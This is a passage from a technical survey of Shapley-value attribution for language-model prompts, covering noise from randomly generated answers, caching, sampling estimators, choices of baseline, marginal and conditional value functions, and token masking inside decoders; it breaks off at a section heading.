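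Shapley values can vary widely between runs. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) used them to measure how much individual training images contributed to a classifier's accuracy, and repeated the calculation five times, changing only the random seeds used in training. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.04, so the rankings were close to unrelated. Attributions for prompts are probably more stable, because a word in a prompt can change the whole answer while a single training image hardly affects a classifier, but the only way to know is to repeat the calculation.

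### Similarity to a random answer

TokenSHAP and llmSHAP score each new answer by its similarity to the answer to the full prompt. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) turns each answer into a list of word counts, gives common words less weight, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cosine is 1 for identical answers and 0 for answers with no words in common, so "flu" and "influenza" score 0. llmSHAP instead compares embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together.

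The answer to the full prompt, which serves as the reference, is random too. Suppose the model diagnoses influenza with probability 0.6 if the prompt mentions a fever and 0.4 if it doesn't, and diagnoses a cold the rest of the time. Let the score be 1 if a new answer matches the reference answer and 0 if not. If the reference is "influenza", the expected attribution of "fever" is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the reference is "cold", it is −0.2. Averaging over many runs for each coalition does not remove this difference, because each reference answer defines its own expected game.

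Scoring the full prompt by comparing the reference answer with itself can also inflate attributions, because the score is then always exactly 1. TokenSHAP's definition of the score has this effect. Suppose the model answers "influenza" with probability 0.6 whether or not the prompt includes "fever". If "influenza" is the reference, "fever" gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, although a second run of the full prompt would also match only 60% of the time. With n tokens as players, the Shapley formula gives each token 1/n of this surplus, even if the token has no effect. Drawing a separate answer to score the full prompt avoids the surplus.

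### Redrawing and caching

In 2025 llmSHAP's developers examined which axioms survive when the model's answers are random. They began with the most literal implementation, which runs the model again every time a coalition appears in the formula. With two symptoms, "fever" and "cough", the attributions are:

$$\phi_{\text{fever}}=\tfrac12\bigl(V(\text{fever})-V(\varnothing)\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(V(\text{both})-V(\text{cough})\bigr)$$

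$$\phi_{\text{cough}}=\tfrac12\bigl(V(\text{cough})-V(\varnothing)\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(V(\text{both})-V(\text{fever})\bigr)$$

V(fever) is added in fever's attribution and subtracted in cough's, each time with weight 1/2. The two terms normally cancel, which is why the attributions sum to V(both) − V(∅), as efficiency requires. But if the first run gives 0.6 and the second gives 0.8, −0.1 remains in the sum. V(cough) can leave a similar remainder. Efficiency therefore fails in almost every individual calculation, although the remainders average out to zero.

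Caching, which means running each coalition once and reusing its stored score, restores efficiency because both appearances of V(fever) are then the same number. It also reduces the number of runs needed for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024. The examples in llmSHAP's *Tutorials* turn caching on.

llmSHAP's developers say that averaging several runs per coalition steadies the attributions but does not restore efficiency. This is true if the software calculates a new average each time a coalition appears. If it stores one average per coalition, the terms cancel exactly as they do with one stored run.

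They also show that symmetry and the null-player axiom hold with or without a cache, but only with respect to the observed scores. For example, a token gets zero attribution if adding it never changes an observed score. When answers are random, the observed scores will usually change even when the added token has no effect on the model, so this condition is rarely met.

### Sliding windows

Caching still requires running the model on every coalition, so llmSHAP also offers a method that needs fewer runs. It moves a window of neighbouring features along the prompt, calculates Shapley values within each window with all features outside it present, and averages each feature's values across windows. For ten features and a window of three, this takes at most 64 runs.

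The developers prove that this method violates efficiency and symmetry with a game of four features, a to d. The score is 1 for {a, b} and for {b, c}, 2 for all four features and 0 for every other coalition. However, their printed attributions match a version of the algorithm in which the outside features are absent, not the algorithm they give.

| | a | b | c | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
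| As printed in 2025 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Outside features present | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3.25 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |

In the first window, for example, c and d are always present, so the score is 2 if a and b are both present and 0 otherwise, and a and b each get 1. The conclusion is still correct. The attributions should sum to 2, and a and c should get equal amounts because they have equal effects in every coalition. They get different amounts because a falls in one window and c in two. A feature with no effect on any score does get zero.

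### The symptom experiment

The developers compared these methods on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, using prompts that listed 4 to 10 symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to a low 0.2. They treated the uncached Shapley calculation as the gold standard and measured the cosine similarity between its attributions and those from each of the other methods. The cached version stayed close to this standard most consistently as the number of symptoms grew. Removing one symptom at a time from the full prompt gave the least consistent results, and a window of three fell in between.

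This is modest evidence for caching. The gold standard is itself noisy, so even a perfect method would not match it exactly. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on the scale of the attributions, so a method can score well even if its total is wrong. The developers tested one model and describe the experiment mainly as an illustration of their theory.

### Noise that caching leaves in place

Caching makes the attributions add up, but it does not make them more accurate. Take a two-token prompt in which token 1 has no effect on the distribution of answers, and let each coalition's score vary independently with standard deviation s. Token 1's attribution is

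$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl(V(1)-V(\varnothing)+V(1,2)-V(2)\bigr)$$

Token 1 doesn't change the expected score, so its attribution is zero on average. But the attribution combines four independent scores, each multiplied by one half, so its variance is 4 × s²/4 = s². A token with no effect therefore typically gets an attribution about s away from zero. Caching scores doesn't reduce this variance, because the formula for a single token uses each coalition only once.

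With a longer prompt of ten tokens and all 1,024 coalitions, the standard deviation falls to about 0.22s, but an equal share of the total falls from a half to a tenth, so the noise is slightly larger relative to that share. The Shapley formula gives a lot of weight to a few coalitions, especially the empty and full ones, so their noise does not average out. The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, which reduces the noise for ten tokens to about 0.06s. Wang and Jia recommend it for noisy scores for a related reason, that it tolerates the largest worst-case errors before two clearly different players swap ranks. However, the Banzhaf value lacks the efficiency property, so its attributions need not sum to the total.

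An analyst who wants to keep the Shapley value can average several runs per coalition. Averaging 25 runs reduces the noise to a fifth, but ten tokens have 1,024 coalitions, so this takes 25,600 runs.

### Sampling only some coalitions

Evaluating only a sample of the coalitions introduces a separate error, even when every score is exact. The simplest approach, permutation sampling, averages each player's marginal contributions over a random sample of joining orders instead of all of them. Enouen and colleagues describe it as standard. In the "not good" example, "good" adds either 2 or −1, so 100 random orders would give a standard error of 1.5/√100 = 0.15.

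Efficiency holds exactly for this estimate. In each order, players join one at a time and each step starts from the previous step's score, so the changes in score add up to v(all) − v(none). A null player gets exactly zero, since it changes nothing in any order. Symmetry holds only on average. If an effect needs two tokens, the one that joins last in each order gets all the credit for that order, so three random orders can't divide it equally.

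KernelSHAP, the sampling method that Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, uses regression instead. It fits a base value plus one number per player to the scores of the sampled coalitions, with weights chosen so that fitting all coalitions would give the exact Shapley values. It also forces the fit to match the scores of the empty and full coalitions, so the attributions always sum to the difference between those two scores.

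That sum is a weak check on the individual attributions. Suppose the score is 1 when tokens 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise, so token 3 never matters. If the sample contains only {1}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} besides the empty and full coalitions, the regression gives tokens 1, 2 and 3 attributions of 0.5, 1 and −0.5. These sum to 1, as they should, but the correct values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A larger sample would correct this.

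| Method, with one stored score per coalition | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions | exact | exact | exact |
| Permutation sampling | exact | on average | exact |
| KernelSHAP on a sample | exact | on average | approximate |
| Sliding window | fails | fails | exact |

If the model's answers are also random and the software caches their scores, sampling more orders brings the estimate closer to the Shapley value of one table of random scores, but doesn't reduce the noise in that table. If the software instead runs the model afresh for each order, more orders reduce both the sampling error and the error from random answers, and the estimate approaches the Shapley value of the expected game. As long as the software uses each score for both neighbouring steps, the attributions still sum to the average observed score of the full prompt minus that of the empty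 one.

### TokenSHAP's estimate

TokenSHAP was an early tool for regenerated text, and its estimate is not a Shapley value. It scores every prompt with exactly one token missing, plus a random sample of other coalitions. Like TabSHAP, it then takes the difference between the average scores with and without a token, which would give the Banzhaf value if the sample covered every coalition.

An estimate from only the one-token removals can be far from either value. Suppose the similarity is 1 after removing token 1, 0.5 after removing token 2 and 0.3 after removing token 3. Token 1 seems not to matter, but its estimate is (0.5 + 0.3)/2 − 1 = −0.6. Tokens 2 and 3 get 0.15 and 0.45. Such estimates always sum to zero before TokenSHAP's final normalisation, whatever the model outputs. The printed algorithm caps the number of coalitions at the number of tokens, so it would never go beyond these removals.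 This is presumably a misprint, since Horovicz and Goldshmidt report results for larger samples.

In those results, sampling more coalitions did not clearly improve accuracy until the sample covered about 40% of all coalitions. Reaching that share takes roughly 400 prompts for ten tokens and more than 400,000 for twenty.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt also inserted random words into prompts and checked whether TokenSHAP gave them less importance than the original words. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked a language model to rate the words, and 0.017 when they assigned importance at random. Random scores should show no difference on average, so a gap of 0.017 suggests that the test itself was noisy or biased, which would make TokenSHAP's advantage less impressive.

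### Newer estimators

Recent work gets more accuracy from the same number of coalitions. *mllm-shap* (2026), a tool for models that take text and audio, offers five estimation methods, including one that allocates its samples to reduce variance and reportedly outperforms Monte Carlo baselines. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many existing estimators, KernelSHAP among them, have the same main source of error. It depends on how the software picks coalitions and on how well a simpler function h approximates the scores. Some methods choose h openly, while others, like KernelSHAP, imply one. With m sampled coalitions S₁ to Sₘ, the explicit version is

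$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(h)+\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\gamma_i(S_t)\bigl(v(S_t)-h(S_t)\bigr)$$

γ corrects for how often the software picks each coalition. The first term is the Shapley value of h, which is easy to compute if h is, for example, a sum of token effects. The samples only correct for the difference between h and the real scores, so the error is small when h approximates those scores well. Liu and colleagues' method, EASE, uses a first batch of coalitions to learn both h and which coalitions to sample next. It had lower error than existing estimators for the same number of evaluations.

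Their analysis assumes that each evaluation returns the exact score. With regenerated text, v(S) in the formula would be a random draw. Even if h matched the expected scores perfectly, the difference would still contain the randomness of the model's answers, which only more runs could average out.

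## What it means for a token to be absent

Every calculation so far has needed a score for prompts with missing tokens, and that score depends on how the analyst fills the gaps. Deleting a token shifts every later token one position earlier. The definitions below instead keep the other tokens in place and put something else in the gap.

Researchers first worked on this problem with tabular data, where a credit model that expects an age and an income can't run on the income alone. Three ways of filling in the missing age have become common, and all three can be applied to text, though not equally well.

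### Baseline, marginal and conditional value functions

Write f(x) for the model's score on an input x, x_S for the features that are present, and S̄ for the set of absent features. The baseline value function takes the absent features from one fixed input b:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})$$

The marginal value function takes them from a random input X and averages over many such inputs, whatever the present features are:

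$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional value function averages only over inputs that match x on the present features:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) mentions a model that uses a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. If the person is 15 and the licence field is absent, the marginal value function fills in "yes" as often as "yes" occurs in the whole population. The conditional value function fills in "no", because 15-year-olds don't have licences. Many authors call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".

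The three definitions can give different attributions even for a simple model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a model that returns its first feature, x₁, and ignores its second, x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. They compare the marginal and conditional definitions, and the table adds a baseline of 0. The input is (1, 1).

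| | Baseline 0 | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v(x₁) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v(x₂) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of x₁ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Attribution of x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The marginal and conditional versions differ only in v(x₂). When x₂ is 1, x₁ must also be 1, so the conditional expected output is 1. The conditional version therefore gives the ignored feature as much credit as the one the model uses. The baseline attributions have a larger sum because they are measured from an output of 0, while the other two are measured from the average output of 1/2.

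With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, both features would get zero, since replacing a 1 with a 1 changes nothing. The average of the results for the two baselines is (1/2, 0), which is the marginal result. Merrick and Taly prove that marginal attributions are always averages of baseline attributions, so they compare the input with a population of other inputs. An analyst can also report how much the attributions vary from one baseline to the next. Conditional attributions are not averages of this kind. In this example, every baseline gives x₂ zero, so no average over baselines could equal its conditional attribution of 1/4.

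### Many Shapley values for one prediction

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that these differences undermine the usual case for the Shapley value, because the many ways to turn a model into a game give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". This is a little too strong, since the value is still unique once the game v is fixed, but uniqueness is no reason to trust one Shapley-based method over another.

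Even a single definition of absence can have several versions. The marginal value function can take all the absent features from the same random row of a table, or take each one from a different row. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies two features, which are both 0 or both 1 with equal chance. With both absent, the expected output is 1/2 in the first version and 1/4 in the second. For the input (1, 1), each feature's Shapley value is 1/4 in the first version and 3/8 in the second.

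Sundararajan and Najmi say much of the confusion arises because Shapley's axioms apply to v, while users care about the model f. In the copied-feature example, the conditional version satisfies the null-player axiom because x₂ does change v. But it fails a similar axiom about the model, which they call Dummy and which requires that a feature that never affects the model's output get zero. On real data, their linear model of diabetes progression used only three of ten features, but the conditional version gave credit to the other seven.

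They also claim that the conditional version violates linearity, but their example depends on changing the list of players. Almost all of the data are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and the input is the very rare (5, 5). They attribute y² with only y as a player, so y gets 22.5, and x with only x as a player, so y gets nothing. They then attribute y² + x with both as players, and y gets 13.25 instead of 22.5. If x and y are players throughout, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25. The example shows that conditional attributions depend on which features are players, even features that the model ignores.

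Another of their objections matters more for text. The obvious way to compute a conditional average is to average the model's output over the dataset rows that match the present features. If no other row shares any of the input's values, each feature alone matches only the input itself, and all features get equal credit whatever the model does. Prompts have nearly the same problem, because almost every prompt is unique and a few of its words would usually identify it in any collection. Accepting approximate matches helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be.

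They prefer the baseline version, which they call Baseline Shapley, and give it a uniqueness theorem of its own. The theorem concerns the model f, not the game v, and needs two axioms in addition to versions of Shapley's:

- Affine Scale Invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the attributions.
- Demand Monotonicity: if the output never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature never lowers its attribution.

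The printed statement omits the efficiency axiom, but the older theorem behind it includes that axiom. Without efficiency, the remaining axioms would still hold if every attribution were doubled.

The result depends on the extra axioms. Replacing Demand Monotonicity with a proportionality axiom leaves Integrated Gradients as the only method. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³ with an input of (5, 1) and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients attributes 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, while Baseline Shapley attributes 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the Integrated Gradients attributions more principled in this case.

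Neither extra axiom has an obvious meaning for tokens, which have no units and no order ("great" is not a larger value of "good"). The theorem also takes the baseline as given, so it gives no basis for choosing whether to replace "not" with "quite", "very" or a blank. Each replacement has its own unique Baseline Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi see this freedom as useful, because the baseline can match the user's question. For someone refused a loan, they suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets no attribution and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. Similarly, if a company can edit only one paragraph of its prompt, the baseline can keep the rest unchanged.

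### True to the model or true to the data

The main dispute in this literature is between the marginal and conditional versions. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but their KernelSHAP method approximates them by treating features as independent, which gives the marginal version. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is better, and they warn against changing the method to approximate the conditional averages more closely.

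Their argument is causal. They distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers that someone enters into the model. In the world, income may depend on age, but a clerk can type a different age into the form and leave the income field alone. The inputs are the causes of the output, and the way to measure the effect of a cause is to set it and leave everything else alone. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value that someone sets rather than observes, this gives the marginal value function:

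$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})]$$

Rozenfeld extends the argument by showing that, for two correlated features, conditional attributions average the results of two causal assumptions, that x₁ influences x₂ and that x₂ influences x₁. Neither is true of the model's inputs, which can be set separately. Suppose the features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the model returns x₂. For the input (1, 1), his formulas attribute 0.6 to x₂ and 0.4 to x₁, which the model doesn't use. He concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation and should not be used.

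That is a good reason not to read a conditional attribution as the effect of changing an input. It is a weaker objection to using the attribution to learn what information the output depends on, which is closer to what defenders of the conditional version have in mind.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for filling gaps with values that depend on the present features. The data manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie. Filling gaps without regard to the present features produces inputs far outside it, such as a handwritten digit with patches from other digits. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its output on them may have little to do with how it handles real ones. The same objection applies to baselines.

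In one experiment, each data point had twenty noisy measurements of the same hidden value, which was either 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five measurements came from the opposite value. A model learned to detect outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should give the most credit to those five measurements. Marginal attributions failed to do this for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional attributions failed much less often. Marginal attributions failed because they rely on mixing two data points, which often creates an outlier even when both points are normal.

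In another experiment, on hidden bias, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, then trained it further to reduce its dependence on the field for sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The average marginal attribution of sex fell to zero, while the conditional attributions remained similar. Someone auditing the second model with marginal attributions might conclude that it treats men and women alike, although it has probably learned to infer sex from other fields.

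Frye and colleagues count this as a clear failure of the marginal version. But its result isn't false, since the second model makes no use of the field. An auditor may need both attributions because they measure different things. The conditional version doesn't distinguish a model that reads the field from one that infers the same information from other inputs.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on the application. Someone refused a loan, for example, wants to know about the bank's particular model. Chen and colleagues predicted loan defaults with logistic regression, then replaced applicants' features with the average value, starting with the feature that had the highest attribution. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked features by marginal attribution.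 This result was almost guaranteed, because a feature's marginal attribution in a linear model equals its weight times its distance from the average, which is the change that the test measured.

In their other case, a biologist wants to find the genes that affect a drug response and does not care about any particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. As Chen and colleagues note, the biologist could instead choose a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes.

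Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) are less optimistic. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, they call the choice between the marginal and conditional versions a "catch-22". The marginal version tests the model on inputs it never learned to handle, and a dishonest developer can exploit this by making the model behave well only on such inputs. The conditional version requires a different distribution for each of the 2ᵈ coalitions of d features, and its results change if the analyst adds a redundant feature.

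To see the second problem, suppose an effect of 1 requires both features A and B, so each gets 1/2 of the credit. Now add C, an exact copy of B, as a third player. Because C carries the same information as B, Kumar and colleagues' formulas give A 2/3 and the two copies 1/6 each. A gains credit although neither the model's predictions nor the data have changed. In a prompt that states the same fact twice, the conditional version would shift credit away from that fact and towards whatever it interacts with. Some researchers try to avoid this by using causal knowledge to restrict the order in which features join.

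For prompts, the choice of how to define absence should usually depend on what the user wants to know. Someone who wants to know what would happen if they reworded an instruction needs a baseline with the new wording. Someone who wants to know which parts of a document predict the model's answer has a better reason to use the conditional version. The marginal version is hard to justify for text. A table's age column means the same thing in every row, but the fifth tokens of two prompts are unrelated, so random replacements mostly produce nonsense.

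### A conditional distribution from the model itself

Estimating the conditional averages for tables is still an active research problem. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) describes the conditional version as standard and estimates it with TabPFN, a pre-trained model for tables that needs no retraining for each coalition. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most of the tests. But the tests used only datasets with few features, so that every coalition could be evaluated, and the approach needs a table of examples with the same columns, which prompts don't have.

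An autoregressive language model already defines a distribution for the missing tokens given the present ones, because it assigns probabilities to the tokens of the prompt as well as those of the response. It therefore needs no outside dataset, unlike a credit model, which estimates an applicant's risk but contains no information about which applicants are common.

If the score is the probability of a response y, the conditional value function becomes

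$$v(S)=\sum_{x'_{\bar S}}p(x'_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,p(y\mid x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})=p(y\mid x_S)$$

Summing over every way of filling the gaps gives the model's own probability of the response given only the tokens that are present. Frye and colleagues derived the same expression for ordinary classifiers, but only in the limit where the classifier matches the true distribution of the data. Here it holds exactly, however bad the model is, because both factors in the sum come from the same distribution. The conditional version therefore describes the model, and in that sense we no longer have to choose between the model and the data.

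The difficulty is that the model predicts only from left to right, while a gap has text on both sides. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* solves this for one missing token with Bayes' rule. Let m be the position of the gap and w a token that could fill it:

$$p(w\mid x_{<m},x_{>m})=\frac{p(w\mid x_{<m})\;p(x_{>m}\mid x_{<m},w)}{\sum_{w'}p(w'\mid x_{<m})\;p(x_{>m}\mid x_{<m},w')}$$

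The first factor in the numerator is the probability of w given the text before the gap. The second is the probability of the rest of the prompt once w is in place. Both are products of next-token probabilities, so the analyst can compute them by putting each candidate in the gap and running the model over the rest of the prompt. Running it over the response as well gives p(y) for each candidate. The value of the masked prompt is the average of p(y) over the candidates, weighted by the formula above.

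Suppose the missing word is either a or b. Given the text before the gap, a has probability 0.9 and b has 0.1. The next prompt token has probability 0.1 after a and 0.9 after b. The response has probability 0.8 if the word is a and 0.2 if it is b. Since 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9 both equal 0.09, the words are equally likely given the whole prompt. The conditional value is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Using only the text before the gap would give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

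The study's attribution score is the log of the response's probability under the full prompt, minus the log of this average. If the actual word is a, the choice of filling makes a large difference to its score:

| What fills the gap | Probability of the response | Score of a |
|---|---|---|
| Always b | 0.2 | 1.39 |
| a or b, given the text on both sides | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| a or b, given the text before the gap | 0.74 | 0.08 |

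### Credit for tokens that the response ignores

Deriving the distribution from the model doesn't remove the problem with copied features. Suppose the prompt in the same example has two tokens, a followed by c, and both are players. The response depends only on the first token. With probability as the score, the conditional values are v(none) = 0.74, v(a) = 0.8, v(c) = 0.5 and v(both) = 0.8. The Shapley values are 0.18 for a and −0.12 for c. Replacing c would not change the response, but c gets a negative attribution because seeing c makes it more likely that the first token was b.

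If the analyst fills gaps only from the text before them, v(c) is 0.74 instead of 0.5, and the attributions become 0.06 for a and 0 for c. This doesn't give the correct conditional average, but it does give the expected result if the model wrote the prompt itself and someone forced it to use certain tokens along the way. Forcing c can't change an earlier token, so c gets no credit as evidence about that token. This is closer to Janzing and colleagues' idea of an intervention, although a forced token could still get credit for its effect on later gaps.

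Conditional averaging also gives little weight to words that the context makes predictable, because the original word is among the possible replacements. Suppose the response has probability 0.8 with the original word and 0.2 with any other. If the context gives the original word a probability of 0.1, the average is 0.26 and the word's score is ln(0.8/0.26), or about 1.12. If the context gives it a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.74 and the score is about 0.08, even though replacing the word with another has the same effect on the response in both cases.

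The experiments in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* fit this pattern. They covered seven prompts and eight models, none with more than two billion parameters. For most tokens with scores near zero, the rest of the prompt left few plausible replacements. The exceptions were mainly in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, where some tokens were hard to predict but had no effect on the response. A low score can therefore mean either that a token doesn't matter or that the other tokens already imply it.

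### Averages of probabilities and of log-probabilities

The earlier definition of a conditional value function averages the score. If the score is a log-probability, this differs from averaging the probabilities and then taking the log. With a and b equally likely, the log of the average is ln 0.5, or −0.69, while the average of the logs is ½(ln 0.8 + ln 0.2) = ln 0.4, or −0.92. Both are defensible, but they define different games. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses the log of the average, which is the model's own log-probability of the response given the present tokens. The average of the logs can be much lower if even one likely replacement makes the response nearly impossible.

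Averaging over the possible missing words needs care if the response has several tokens. Suppose the missing word is equally likely to be *a* or *b*, and the response has two tokens, each with probability 0.8 if the word is *a* and 0.2 if it is *b*. The whole response then has an average probability of ½(0.64) + ½(0.04) = 0.34. Averaging each token separately gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is too low. After the first response token, *a* is four times as likely as *b*, so the second token should have an average probability of 0.68. Attributions for single response tokens add up to the attribution for the whole response only if the analyst updates the probabilities of the possible missing words after each response token.

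### From one gap to a full Shapley calculation

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* removes one token at a time from the full prompt. In game-theoretic terms, each score is v(all) minus v(all but one), just one of the many marginal contributions that a Shapley value averages. The scores therefore don't sum to a fixed total. If two tokens carry the same information, both may score near zero even though removing both would change the response completely.

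A Shapley value also needs coalitions with many gaps, and the exact sum quickly becomes too large to compute. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵏ ways to fill k gaps. For V = 50,000, that is 50,000 for one gap, 2.5 billion for two and 125 trillion for three. Even one gap per calculation took so much computation that the study used a supercomputer's processors, and the amount rose with the size of the vocabulary. The study suggests including only the most likely tokens in future. That should work if the likelihoods take into account the text on both sides of the gap. In the example with a and b, dropping b because it has only a 10% chance given the text before the gap would change the value from 0.5 to 0.8.

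A natural alternative is sampling. The software can let the model fill each gap from left to right, then weight each completed prompt by the probability the model assigns to the fixed tokens that follow the gaps. In the example, a comes up nine times as often as b, but each sample with a gets a ninth of the weight of a sample with b, so the weighted average approaches 0.5. The estimate can be poor with few samples. There is a 35% chance that ten samples contain no b, in which case the estimate is 0.8. Longer prompts make this worse, because a random filling of several early gaps will rarely fit the text that follows. Coalitions that contain only the first few tokens of the prompt are easier, because no fixed prompt tokens follow the gaps and so the samples need no weights.

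### Whether the model knows what people write

The conditional version is only as meaningful as the model's distribution over prompts. A base model learns to predict all kinds of text, including questions. Developers then train it on conversations to make a chat model, but often compute the loss only on its replies. This training does little to keep its predictions of user messages accurate, so its distribution over prompts may be a poor match for real ones. It is unclear how much this affects attributions.

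*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* includes a prompt that begins "The police officer walked into the room" and describes a search for clues. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, assigned much higher probabilities to "customs" and "security" than to "police" in that position. "Police" scored near zero, presumably because the response has the officer examine a door, which a security officer might also do. The score is correct for a comparison with those more likely words, but a user might have wanted to compare a police officer with, say, a burglar.

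Replacing single tokens can also produce words that don't exist. The same model's tokeniser splits "Passage" into two tokens, and the second, "age", had a negative score. One replacement that the model favoured was "entence", which makes "Passentence". The average that defines absence therefore includes some text that no user would write. It also includes only replacements that are exactly one token long. "Not good" could become "very good" or "pretty good", but never just "good", which is probably what many people imagine when they ask what "not" contributes.

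The study describes its method as parameter-free because the user doesn't have to set anything like a number of samples. The results still depend on the choice of score, the use of single tokens as players and the fixed length of the gap.

### Approximate infilling

Some methods save compute by replacing tokens with a few plausible alternatives instead of summing over the whole vocabulary. ReAGent, a method for autoregressive models, replaces some context tokens and measures how much the model's output changes, for example the log-probability of the next token. It repeats this many times and combines the results into an attribution for each token. The user chooses what share of the tokens to replace and how many times to repeat the test, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* points out that the attributions depend on these settings. Earlier work on text classifiers used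 a similar method called "input marginalisation", with weights from a separate language model.

The separate model in such methods is typically a masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps using the text on both sides. It can generate replacements for a gap in one step, without Bayes' rule. But the value function now depends on two models. If the infilling model assigns a and b equal probability and the explained model assigns a much higher probability than b, the result is not the explained model's own p(y | x_S). The value function still defines a valid game, and perhaps a better one if the infilling model models what people write more accurately. However, a change in attributions could come from a change in either model.

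Filling several gaps independently can produce the unrealistic inputs that conditional averaging was meant to avoid. Suppose two neighbouring tokens are missing, and the context makes "San Francisco" and "New York" equally likely. If the software fills each gap independently, half of the results will be "San York" or "New Francisco". Filling the gaps one after another, with each choice conditioned on the earlier ones, prevents this but requires one extra run per gap.

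## What masking does inside the model

Averaging over realistic replacements takes many runs of the model, so most attribution software instead deletes the token, replaces it with a special token, sets its vector to zero, or stops other tokens from attending to it. These shortcuts define different games because they change attention in different ways inside a decoder, the type of network behind most autoregressive models.

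In each attention step, a position gives every token it can see a score s. The softmax function turns the scores into the weights w for averaging the tokens' content vectors c:

$$w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},\qquad a=\sum_j w_j\,c_j$$

A token can affect the output by adding its own content and by taking attention weight away from other tokens. Some ways of removing a token stop both effects, while others stop only the first.

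| Method | Positions of later tokens | Weight on the gap | What the gap contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | move up | none | nothing |
| Mask or padding token | unchanged | some | the special token's content, mixed with earlier text |
| Zero embedding | unchanged | some | nothing at the first layer, earlier text after that |
| Blocking at all layers and positions | unchanged | none | nothing |
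| Blocking at the target position only | unchanged | none from the target | nothing directly, but later tokens still carry its information |

### Deletion

Deletion removes the token and closes the gap. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the vectors before the gap stay the same. Every later token moves one position closer to the text before the gap. This probably matters little for a single word, but deleting a sentence of forty tokens moves everything after it by forty positions.

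Deletion also joins words that were apart in the prompt. Suppose a prompt mentions "new shops in York" and each word is a player. The coalition of "new" and "York" becomes "new York", which the model may process as the American city. That coalition's score then includes an effect that the two words don't have in the original phrase, and the Shapley formula gives each word a share of it.

Masking can also change the tokens. Suppose a tokeniser splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and the software removes the middle piece. If it edits the list of tokens, the model receives "un" and "able" separately, a split it may rarely have seen. If it edits the text and runs the tokeniser again, the model may receive the single token "unable". This is an ordinary word, but it has its own meaning, and the two remaining players no longer have separate tokens.

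These problems are smaller when the masked units are larger. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method that explains a model's written reasoning by deleting whole sentences or steps, running the model on the remaining text, and recording the average log-probability of each later step. Text with a missing sentence usually still reads as ordinary text, although a later step may refer to a result that was deleted. Deletion also needs no access to the model's internal vectors.

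### Mask and padding tokens

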